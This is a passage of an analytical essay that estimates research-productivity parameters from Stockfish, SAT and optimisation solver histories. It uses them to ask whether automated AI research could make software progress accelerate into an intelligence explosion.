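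The simulation only weakly supports that assumption. Chollet used random values because he had no data, and advised readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog". The simulation also uses a fixed pool of discoveries, which guarantees that later researchers find less. The reported scores don't fall exponentially, because the percentage drop would then be the same each time, and the first drop is 61 percent while the second is only 21 percent. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the measure, as it does for chess engines, and Chollet judged it by the importance of discoveries.

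Still, if research effort matters at all, there is strong evidence that improvements get harder to find, and the sceptical argument assumes that effort does matter. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset its falling productivity. Chollet expected science to slow down as society devotes less to it. In both accounts, effort speeds up progress. If it did not, steady progress alongside growing effort would not be a sign that ideas were getting harder to find, as Erdil and colleagues point out about the US figures.

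A sceptic who accepts premise 2 can still argue that a surge in effort would achieve little in the end. How much it would achieve depends on r. Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32 for the US economy, if λ is 1, and Erdil and colleagues estimate it at about 0.25. With those values, a thousandfold rise in effort would multiply productivity by between six and nine before the pace of growth fell back to its old level. With Stockfish's r of 0.825, it would multiply productivity by about 300. Both calculations hold effort at its new level, whereas AI researchers who improve their own software could keep increasing it.

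### Does progress attract effort?

Effort and progress can also move together because people put more work into research that is going well. After the 2020 neural network made many new ideas worth trying, Stockfish's developers may have submitted more tests, and volunteers may have lent more computers. Tests and efficiency gains would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. But if people work harder when progress stalls, the estimate would be too low. Erdil and colleagues say the bias could go either way and that they did not correct for it.

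The same problem affects the case for pessimism. Chip makers may have hired more researchers because transistors were getting harder to shrink and they wanted to keep up with Moore's law. If so, the fact that the pace stayed constant while research effort rose 18-fold doesn't show that effort is ineffective, because the pace might have collapsed without the increase.

Economists usually deal with reverse causation by looking for something that affects progress only by changing research effort. For Stockfish, this might be a company's decision to lend its idle servers to Fishtest for a year and then take them back for reasons unrelated to Stockfish's progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but didn't find a convincing one with enough data.

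Experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter decides how much effort to apply. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each achieves. Trammell proposes setting larger and larger groups of AI agents to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. A carefully designed experiment would also separate λ from β for AI researchers, to whom the human estimates may not apply.

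## Was progress smooth because research effort was smooth?

Software progress may have been steady because research effort grew steadily, since the Stockfish data suggest that effort affects the pace of progress. But it could also have been steady for other reasons. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because they imply different outcomes if effort suddenly rose a hundredfold.

### Four explanations

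The counter-argument is that progress was steady because human effort was. The number of people publishing on solvers grew by 7 or 8 percent a year, so nobody saw how a surge in effort would affect progress. If this is right, a sudden rise in effort would make the software improve faster.

Progress may also have been smooth because developers make many small improvements each year, and those that turn out better than expected largely offset those that turn out worse. If so, more effort would bring more improvements per year, and progress would be faster but still smooth.

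A field may also progress at a pace largely independent of research effort. Perhaps an idea becomes usable only once the other ideas, tools or computers it depends on exist, and extra researchers can't do much to speed up their arrival. Hanson's hypothesis that hardware sets the pace is one example.

Lastly, progress may not have been smooth. Testers average results over many problems and often plot them on logarithmic scales, and both can hide jumps.

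| Why progress looked smooth | What a lasting hundredfold rise in effort would do |
|---|---|
| Effort grew steadily | Make the curve steeper |
| Many small gains averaged out | Make the curve steeper but keep it smooth |
| Ideas matured in their own time | Change little |
| Scores hid the jumps | No prediction about pace, but single problems would still see jumps |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Steady effort mainly explains the slope of the curve, and averaging explains why it is so smooth.

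### The neural network in Stockfish

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. On 6 August the developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), trained on evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games, and 89 points in 40,000 longer games on more processor threads. By Erdil and colleagues' conversion, either result means Stockfish's efficiency rose about 1.9-fold in a day.

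Most changes to Stockfish bring far smaller gains than NNUE did. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) describes a patch whose benefit took about 179,000 test games to detect. The wins and losses imply a gain of 1.3 points in the shorter games and 2.0 in the longer ones. NNUE's gain was roughly 45 to 70 times as large.

Stockfish's developers reported in 2021 that the engine had gained about 80 Elo points a year over the previous five years, so NNUE brought slightly more than a year's usual progress at once. That is enough to contradict the claim that there were no jumps, but on a chart of yearly data it would look like one unusually good year.

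A surge in testing can't plausibly explain the jump. With λ at 0.392, fitting a year's progress into a month would take more than 500 times the usual number of tests, and the number of tests grew only about eightfold per decade. Erdil and colleagues had daily test counts but still couldn't model the jump well without a random term that allowed for it.

Much of the work behind NNUE took place outside Stockfish. Yu Nasu invented this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and other programmers later adapted it. Even after Stockfish adopted the network, its training code stayed in a separate project, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Fishtest's counts don't include this outside effort, but the effort needn't have surged in the summer of 2020 to cause a jump in Stockfish's strength. Improving the network did nothing for Stockfish's strength until the network became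 stronger than the old formula. The developers could then switch to it and get the accumulated gains all at once.

In older chess ratings, from a list that used equivalent hardware throughout, Grace found two large jumps in the top engine's rating, in 2006 and 2008. Both came with new versions of an engine called Rybka, while twelve other changes of leader barely raised the top rating. So progress can come in jumps even if effort is steady.

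### Why the Stockfish model needed heavy tails

To estimate λ and β from Stockfish's history, Erdil and colleagues needed a random process that could produce an upward trend, small fluctuations and an occasional jump. A common choice is a Wiener process with drift. In each short interval, it adds a fixed amount of progress plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Very large steps almost never occur in a normal distribution. If Stockfish's patches gained 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a gain of 93 points would be 61 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers fit a model that assumes a normal distribution to data that contain such a jump, their estimates of λ and β may be biased.

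Erdil and colleagues therefore used stable distributions, a wider family in which a parameter called α determines how common very large steps are. When α is 2, the distribution is normal and the process has no jumps. When α is lower, the distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that the chance of a step falls much more slowly as its size grows. At an α of 1.5, a large step that is ten times as large as another is only about 32 times as rare. Erdil and colleagues also chose distributions in which the jumps go upwards.

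The evidence for heavy tails in Stockfish's progress comes largely from the jump NNUE produced in 2020. To test their model's predictions, Erdil and colleagues fitted it to the first 80 percent of the data, a share they chose so that it would include that jump. Without the jump, the best-fitting α was close to 2, which means almost no jumps. Someone fitting the model in July 2020 would have had seven years of data and little sign that a jump was coming.

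But seven smooth years are weak evidence that jumps don't happen. If jumps like NNUE arrived at random once a decade on average, about half of all seven-year periods would contain none. We also can't estimate their frequency well from a single case. Jumps remain uncommon in histories that Erdil and colleagues simulated with the fitted model.

### How small gains average out

Suppose developers make 100 independent improvements to a program each year, and the standard deviation of the gains equals their mean. The yearly total then averages 100 times the mean gain. Because the variances of independent gains add, the standard deviation of the total is √100, or 10, times the mean gain, so the yearly total varies by about 10 percent. With 1,000 improvements a year, it varies by about 3 percent, which would be hard to see in most of the solver data.

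This works at any level of effort. If more effort raised the number of improvements from 100 to 600 a year, progress would be six times as fast and the variation would fall from 10 percent to 4 percent.

Averaging smooths progress less when improvements depend on each other. After NNUE arrived, for example, the developers trained a larger network with a better design and more data, none of which would have helped the old formula. Even if the gains within a year have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the total varies by about 14 percent with 100 improvements and still by about 10 percent with 1,000.

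Heavy tails also weaken averaging, because one large gain can outweigh many small ones. With normal noise, ten times as many gains reduce the relative variation by a factor of 3.2. With an α of 1.5, they reduce it by a factor of only 2.2, and as α approaches 1, averaging hardly helps. In Stockfish, a typical year's gain of 80 points takes 40 to 80 patches worth 1 to 2 points each. A single change worth 90 points more than doubles that year's total, however regularly the small patches arrive.

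### What SAT averages hide

Progress on individual SAT problems varied much more than the averages suggest. For the 189 problems behind Grace's average, the ratios of later to earlier solving times were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so solvers became many times faster on some problems and hardly improved on others. About 6 percent of the solving times changed by less than 1 percent, and a few problems took two to ten times as long as before.

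The average over so many problems can be stable even though individual results vary. If the ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 189 of them would have a standard error of only about 2 percentage points. The real average is less precise because a few problems became much slower.

Harder problems also improved more. Times fell by 24 percent a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9 percent for those that had taken less than one second. The measured pace therefore depends on the mix of problems, and a change in the mix can create or hide a bump.

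Progress on a single problem can be sudden. In Marques-Silva's list, the solvers of 1994, 1996 and 1998 all failed to solve the same problem in 3,000 seconds, and a 2001 solver solved it in 2.9 seconds. That is at least a thousandfold gain in three years, while Grace's average rate would give about a twofold gain. Another problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, but solvers then needed five years to get another eleven times faster on it. These cases show that an engineer who needs to solve one particular problem may see no progress for years and then a great deal at once. They don't show how common such jumps are, because they were hand-picked and the hardware is unknown.

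The optimisation record is uneven even after averaging. Grace noted that some versions of the solver CPLEX brought more than five times as much progress as others. A logarithmic chart covering sixteen years can make such differences look minor. Similarly, a 90-point step takes up only 2.5 percent of the height of a chart from 0 to 3,600 Elo points, but the same step nearly doubles the value on a chart of efficiency.

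### Jumps in other technologies

To compare jumps across different scales, researchers at AI Impacts counted how many years of progress at the previous rate each jump equalled. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises their results for 37 technological trends. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, each brought more than a century of progress by this measure. About a third of the trends contained such a jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the team chose trends in which it suspected jumps.

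Computer chess was one of the smoother trends. AI Impacts measured its largest jump, in 2008, as equal to only four years of earlier progress. NNUE came after these data end, but its gain of slightly more than one year of progress would have been too small to count.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When one made the crossing in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liners. NNUE produced a similar jump once it became stronger than the old formula.

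The survey doesn't show whether steady effort prevents jumps. One of Grace's open questions is whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a trend. A sudden rise in effort may sometimes help cause a jump, since nuclear weapons came out of a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. But they also used a newly discovered source of energy, so it's hard to separate the two causes.

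### Do ideas mature in their own time?

The Stockfish estimate of λ suggests, though not decisively, that a field's pace depends at least partly on research effort.

Stockfish offers another test because its development changed suddenly in early 2013, when Fishtest opened the project to volunteers. By the time a tester wrote *Stockfish Progression*, more than 900 developers and testers had contributed ideas for over 15,000 tests and more than 600 years of processor time. The tester played monthly versions of the engine against each other on the same type of processor, and credited Fishtest with a dramatic increase in strength. In the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, one participant thought 120 Elo points a year was too high an estimate and the gain was closer to 80.

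Even 80 points is about twice the 37 points a year that software improvements brought to the best engines between 2006 and 2013. The comparison is rough, because matches between versions of one engine can exaggerate gains, and Stockfish wasn't yet the top-rated engine, so it may have had easier improvements left to make. But we would expect such an increase if effort matters, and the increase is hard to explain if chess ideas arrive at a set pace regardless of effort.

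The history of NNUE partly supports the idea that fields set their own pace. Stockfish's developers couldn't have borrowed the network before someone invented it for another game. However, they adopted it about two years later, and a larger team might have adopted it sooner. The transatlantic telegraph also shows that timing can depend on effort. The first cable failed in 1858 after about a month, and the next working one took eight more years, mostly for lack of support. Grace thought that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, might have brought the telegraph forward by years.

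None of this rules out the weaker claim that outside ideas limit how much extra effort can achieve. There is no comparable evidence for SAT or optimisation solvers, because nobody has recorded how a sudden change in effort affected their progress.

### A hundredfold rise in effort

The Stockfish estimates suggest what would happen if effort does matter. Suppose the number of tests rose a hundredfold overnight and stayed there. With λ at 0.392, progress would at first be about 6 times as fast as before (100^0.392). Improvements would then get harder to find. With β at 0.476, the pace would be back at its old level once efficiency had risen by a factor of about 44 (100^(0.392/0.476)).

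Jones's equation also shows how long this would take. If Stockfish had been improving at its average rate of 55 percent a year, ignoring random variation, the next four years would look like this:

| Year after the rise | Efficiency gain during the year | Total gain since the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 2 | 2.5-fold | 14-fold |
| 3 | 1.9-fold | 27-fold |
| 4 | 1.6-fold | 44-fold |

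Without the extra effort, the same 44-fold gain would take about 24 years. If the time ideas take to mature didn't depend on effort at all, the extra tests wouldn't shorten those 24 years.

These numbers extrapolate far beyond the data, because nobody has seen how Stockfish's rate of improvement responds to a sudden hundredfold rise in research effort. Changing λ by one standard error moves the initial speed-up from about 6-fold to 4-fold or 9-fold. The true response could also be much weaker if researchers ran out of good ideas to test.

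In the fitted model, extra effort speeds up jumps and small gains equally. If a jump like NNUE came once a decade on average, a sixfold pace would at first bring one about every 20 months. Small gains would also come six times as fast, so a 90-point jump, which used to equal more than a year's progress, would equal about two months' worth. Progress would be faster, and also smoother relative to the usual yearly gain.

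That result assumes that more effort finds the same mix of large and small improvements, only sooner. If AI researchers took on projects too large for any human team, they might find bigger improvements. Steady effort can explain why software progress had a steady slope, but not why it had no jumps. Averaging seems the most likely explanation for that, but it smooths progress only if no single improvement is large enough to dominate the total.

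## What changes when the researchers are themselves software?

Human researchers think at a roughly constant speed, so each of them has always had about a year of working time per calendar year. This makes it impossible to tell from records of past progress whether working time or calendar time matters. If programs do the research, faster chips or more efficient software would let the same researchers do more thinking in a calendar year. More efficient software would also let the same hardware run more of them.

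### Calendar time and researcher time

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explored this difference with a thought experiment about computer chips. He assumed that chips double in speed every eighteen months. In suitable units, their speed s after a time t is

s = e^t

Two hypotheses fit this history equally well. Chip speed might grow exponentially with calendar time or with the time engineers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Yudkowsky preferred the second because engineers' work is a plausible cause of faster chips, while the passage of time alone is not.

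He then imagined that the engineers are uploads, meaning simulations of human brains that run as software on the chips they design. Everyone else in the economy is an upload too, and robots speed up at the same rate, so the engineers never have to wait for slow factories or customers. Let y be the amount of researcher time that has passed. Researcher time passes at a rate equal to the speed of the chips, so dy/dt = s. If chip speed depends on researcher time, then s = e^y, and therefore

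dy/dt = e^y

The first doubling still takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, but they now run twice as fast, so only 9 calendar months pass. The third takes 4.5 calendar months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into three years. (If the engineers moved to faster chips continuously rather than once per doubling, the first doubling would take 13 months and the whole series 26.) Yudkowsky did not think this could happen, since physics presumably rules out infinite computation in a finite time.

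Running engineers as software on the chips they design does not remove obstacles to progress. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in chip progress starting in 2020. Uploaded engineers would also experience ten years without faster chips. But if they had started at human speed on 2008 chips, eight doublings would have made them 256 times as fast by 2020, so those ten years would take only about two weeks of calendar time. If progress stopped for good, it would stop for the uploads too. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, used to optimise itself. It gets faster once, but optimising itself again brings no further gain.

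Chip engineers already use computers in their work, but Yudkowsky guessed that better computers would speed up Moore's law only slightly. If Intel's engineers had only computers from ten years earlier, he guessed, chips would double in speed every nineteen months instead of every eighteen, and with sealed computers from ten years in the future, every seventeen. A commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate modern chip designs on 1998 machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, at little cost compared with its other spending. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, however, giving them chips from six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast.

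The thought experiment also depends on a growing number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that eighteen months of work has kept producing a doubling only because more and more researchers have been working on it. Yudkowsky's scenario preserves this growth because the whole economy speeds up and the research workforce expands faster too. With a fixed number of uploads, each doubling would probably take longer than the last, even in the uploads' subjective time.

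### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in the comments that several factors can reinforce each other in a loop without growth accelerating. He also called the model extremely stark because it left out "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AI systems would not take off.

Hanson expanded on this in other posts from the same debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that dozens of factors usually grow together and many of them speed up others, yet the total still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that speed each other up, and omits everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily imply acceleration to infinity. For that to happen in reality, the feedback between the two factors would have to be much stronger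 than everything working against it.

One of Hanson's examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". The tools sped up only part of the team's work, so each improvement contributed little to the next.

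Engelbart's experience is good evidence about tools for human researchers but weaker evidence about AI systems that do all of the research, because no slow human step would remain to limit the gains. Hanson's point about diminishing returns applies in both cases, and any serious model of the loop has to include them.

Hanson thought historical trends were a reason to watch for a several-year transition, within the next century, to world economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a single AI project could race far ahead of all the others.

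### Outside effort for solvers, a feedback loop for AI

A better SAT solver does not add researchers to the field. It may help engineers check chip designs, and better chips let developers test more ideas for solvers, but this feedback is indirect and weak. When solver developers use AI systems, the extra research effort comes from outside their field.

If that effort rises once and then stays level, solver progress speeds up and then gradually slows, as in the hundredfold example for Stockfish. But if AI researchers keep getting cheaper to run, effort keeps growing, and in Jones's equation the growth rate of solver efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of effort.

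Forethought estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient roughly every six months. If solver developers ran AI researchers on a fixed amount of hardware, research effort would also double every six months. With Stockfish's r of 0.825, the engine's efficiency would eventually double about every seven months. For SAT solvers, the naive method gives an r of about 2 after correcting for measured hardware speeds, so their efficiency would eventually double about every three months. Solver progress would be steady again, but AI progress would determine its pace, without any solver having to improve itself.

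AI software, by contrast, can be both the researcher and the thing that the research improves.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be at the start. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies now employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

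That estimate depends on AI systems as good as human experts costing about as much to run as today's, which may not be true at first. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until the systems became more efficient.

### The threshold for acceleration

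In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies.

The pace of progress then depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which two copies write in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before. In this case, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress keeps a constant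 pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Jones's equation gives the general condition. As in that example, research effort E is proportional to software efficiency A if AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, and putting this into the equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (kA)^λ = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

The left-hand side is the pace of progress. As the software improves, the pace rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

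Yudkowsky's example left out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Each of his doublings takes half as long as the one before, so λ − β must be 1. That would be true if adding researchers caused no duplicated work (λ = 1) and improvements never got harder to find (β = 0).

Stockfish can't do research on itself, but its parameters can illustrate a loop just below the threshold. With λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take eleven and a half years, compared with 47 years if research effort stayed fixed. So even a loop too weak to make progress accelerate can make it much faster than it would be without one.

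Stockfish's estimated r is also not clearly below the threshold of 1. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, and it depends on how effort is measured.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to AI research. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so AI software would improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

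This calculation starts from today's pace of progress, but millions of automated researchers would probably speed progress up immediately. Forethought's rough guess is that the doubling time would fall to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, a further tenfold acceleration would take less than four months.

But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so the second half of the workforce would contribute more than the first. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The high value probably comes from Ho and Whitfill's method, which provides very little information about λ here, as with the solvers.

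The result depends heavily on λ. The table varies only λ and β, keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at four and a half months.

| λ | β | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Total software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 44 months | 15-million-fold |
| 0.39 (as for Stockfish) | 0.28 | 56 months | 1.4-billion-fold |

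With λ at 1, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which is still fast. With λ at 0.5, it takes more than three and a half years, and the software must first become 15 million times as efficient. Software may never get that much better on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues and Forethought both expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought sees no reason for the limits to lie just above human ability. So even if r starts above 1, a low λ could mean that the acceleration ends before it becomes dramatic.

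It is also uncertain whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Forethought puts r between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if computing hardware stays fixed. The report starts from measurements in several fields, including the estimates for Stockfish and the solvers, and gives the most weight to those from AI. It then adjusts upwards because the measurements miss new abilities and many of the improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Each might double r, but the adjustments are judgements rather than measurements.

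The outcomes differ widely across that range. Forethought works through cases in which the first doubling takes one month and no work is duplicated. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

### Tasks that only people can do

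All these calculations assume that AI systems can do every part of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before they can, when AI systems do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks depend on each other, so too little work on one holds back the whole project.

In this model, AI can improve in efficiency and in capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli shows that progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and that rapid gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other.

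If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's main assumption, extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, but research output still has a ceiling, even with unlimited compute. That ceiling would be about six times what people could produce alone if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it could do 90 percent. If tasks could not make up for each other at all, the ceilings would be two and ten times.

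If only capability improves, AI systems take over more of the tasks, but a fixed amount of compute has to cover all of them. Total AI labour doesn't grow, while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1. The main estimate for efficiency is 1.07. AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research workforce at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and r is the first logarithmic growth rate divided by the second. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the research organisation METR's measurements of the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work still done by people.

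To allow for errors in these inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in only 7 percent. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

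Another reason to be cautious about the 1.07 is that it comes from the naive method, which gave almost three times the fitted value for Stockfish. The true r for efficiency could be well below 1 if AI progress has been using up its easier improvements, or higher than 1.07 if progress has been accelerating. The two growth rates also come from partly different years. Most of the efficiency figures cover either a short recent period or much older models, while the workforce figures begin in late 2022.

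The model also never reaches full automation, because people always do some share of the tasks, however small. Tadepalli therefore considers it unsuitable for a world in which AI does all the research. The simpler condition that r is above 1 is a better guide there.

Hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite another theoretical model, in which Davidson, Halperin and others reached a similar conclusion for software and hardware research together. But Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

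### Would better researchers follow the same curve?

The estimates of r come from research done by people. Applying them to AI means assuming that a better AI system is equivalent to some larger number of ordinary researchers. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own example, which he thought missed the interesting part of the problem because the uploads think faster but no better. He noted that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one.

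Tadepalli makes the same point about AI research. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible. Tadepalli's own model only partly avoids this problem. It allows for tasks that AI can't do, but on the tasks AI can do, it treats better work as equivalent to cheaper work. It therefore leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI systems that are better than any person at choosing what to research.

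Better researchers could also change how quickly improvements get harder to find. The historical figures reflect how hard it was for people to find new ideas after the easier ones had been found. An AI system could read far more than any person, and might notice easy improvements that everyone had missed. If so, β would be lower for a while than those figures suggest.

Other differences could work against acceleration. Copies of one AI system may think alike and so duplicate each other's work more than a varied group of people would, which would lower λ. Doubling training efficiency also may not make the next system twice as useful. Most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency because it is easier to measure, but the efficiency of running a trained system determines how many copies fit on the same hardware.

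Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly better software increases research effort. Suppose that effort is proportional to A^c rather than to A. Effort then grows proportionally faster than A if c is above 1, perhaps because the AI systems become better researchers as well as cheaper to run, and proportionally slower if c is below 1. Progress accelerates if c times r is greater than 1.

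With Stockfish's r of 0.825, the loop accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency lets the AI workforce do the work of more than about 2.3 times as many researchers. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, the loop slows down if that multiple is less than about 1.65. Either condition could easily be true. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to having exactly twice as many researchers.

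Readers could therefore take the calculated timelines too seriously. A commenter on Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which makes a forecast of this kind, worried that people would mistake the formality of the estimates for evidence. The criticism is fair for a figure such as 17 months, which becomes 44 months if λ is 0.5 instead of 1.40. It applies less to the threshold, which is the condition that would have to hold for progress to accelerate.

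The objection also applies to both sides. If data about human researchers reveal little about better minds, they can't establish that AI progress will explode or that it will continue at the old pace. Someone who rejects Ho and Whitfill's estimates because they are based on human researchers has the same reason to reject an extrapolation from decades of human work on solvers.

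## Would limited compute or elapsed time keep the pace steady?

Human labour and computer speed both grew steadily while solvers and chess engines improved. AI systems could supply far more research labour within months, but more chips require factories and data centres that take years to build. If faster hardware was the main reason software kept improving, a surge in labour alone might achieve little. Some experiments also take months, regardless of how many researchers there are.

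### Hardware improved at a similar rate

In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson quoted several comparisons of hardware and software progress from Grace's forthcoming report. The table combines three of them with Koch and colleagues' results for optimisation solvers. The last column is software's logarithmic growth rate divided by hardware's.

| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Ratio of growth rates |
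|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear systems (large sets of equations with few variables in each) | 25 years | 10,000-fold | 1-million-fold | 1.5 |
| N-body simulation (how stars and other bodies move under gravity) | 30 years | 10-million-fold | 10-billion-fold | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | About 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 0.7 |
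| Mixed-integer programming | About 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1.3 |

In all five cases, the two growth rates are within a factor of two of each other. The first three rows may overstate software progress, because people tend to quote the algorithms that improved most. Grace noted, for example, that the report's physics simulations were selected after the fact to show software gains.

Hanson suggested that hardware could set the pace of software in a second way, besides letting people try out more algorithms. Researchers might already know better algorithms that help only once machines are fast enough for large problems. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 1,000n. At size 100, the old algorithm is ten times as fast. At size 10,000, the new one is ten times as fast, and at size 100,000 it is a hundred times as fast. As people move to larger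 problems, software appears to make steady progress even though nobody has had a new idea.

The effect of a surge in labour on the same computers depends on which explanation is right. If computers limit the number of experiments, more researchers could still speed up progress somewhat by choosing and designing experiments better. If computers determine which algorithms are worth using, the extra researchers would have to find improvements that work at the present scale. Hardware may also never have limited software much, since the two could have grown together without one causing the other.

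We can't tell from the trends which is right, because labour and hardware both grew steadily. Estimating λ from steady growth has the same problem. The Stockfish estimate doesn't separate the two either, because Fishtest mostly measures machine time.

Two cases provide a weak test of Hanson's prediction about algorithms that run as a single sequence of steps, and they conflict. Gains in the speed of single processors slowed in the mid-2000s. Progress in linear programming slowed at about the same time, which fits the hypothesis, since the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is hard to split across processors. But SAT solvers kept improving, including Kissat, which runs on a single processor core.

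### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"). In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies one to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

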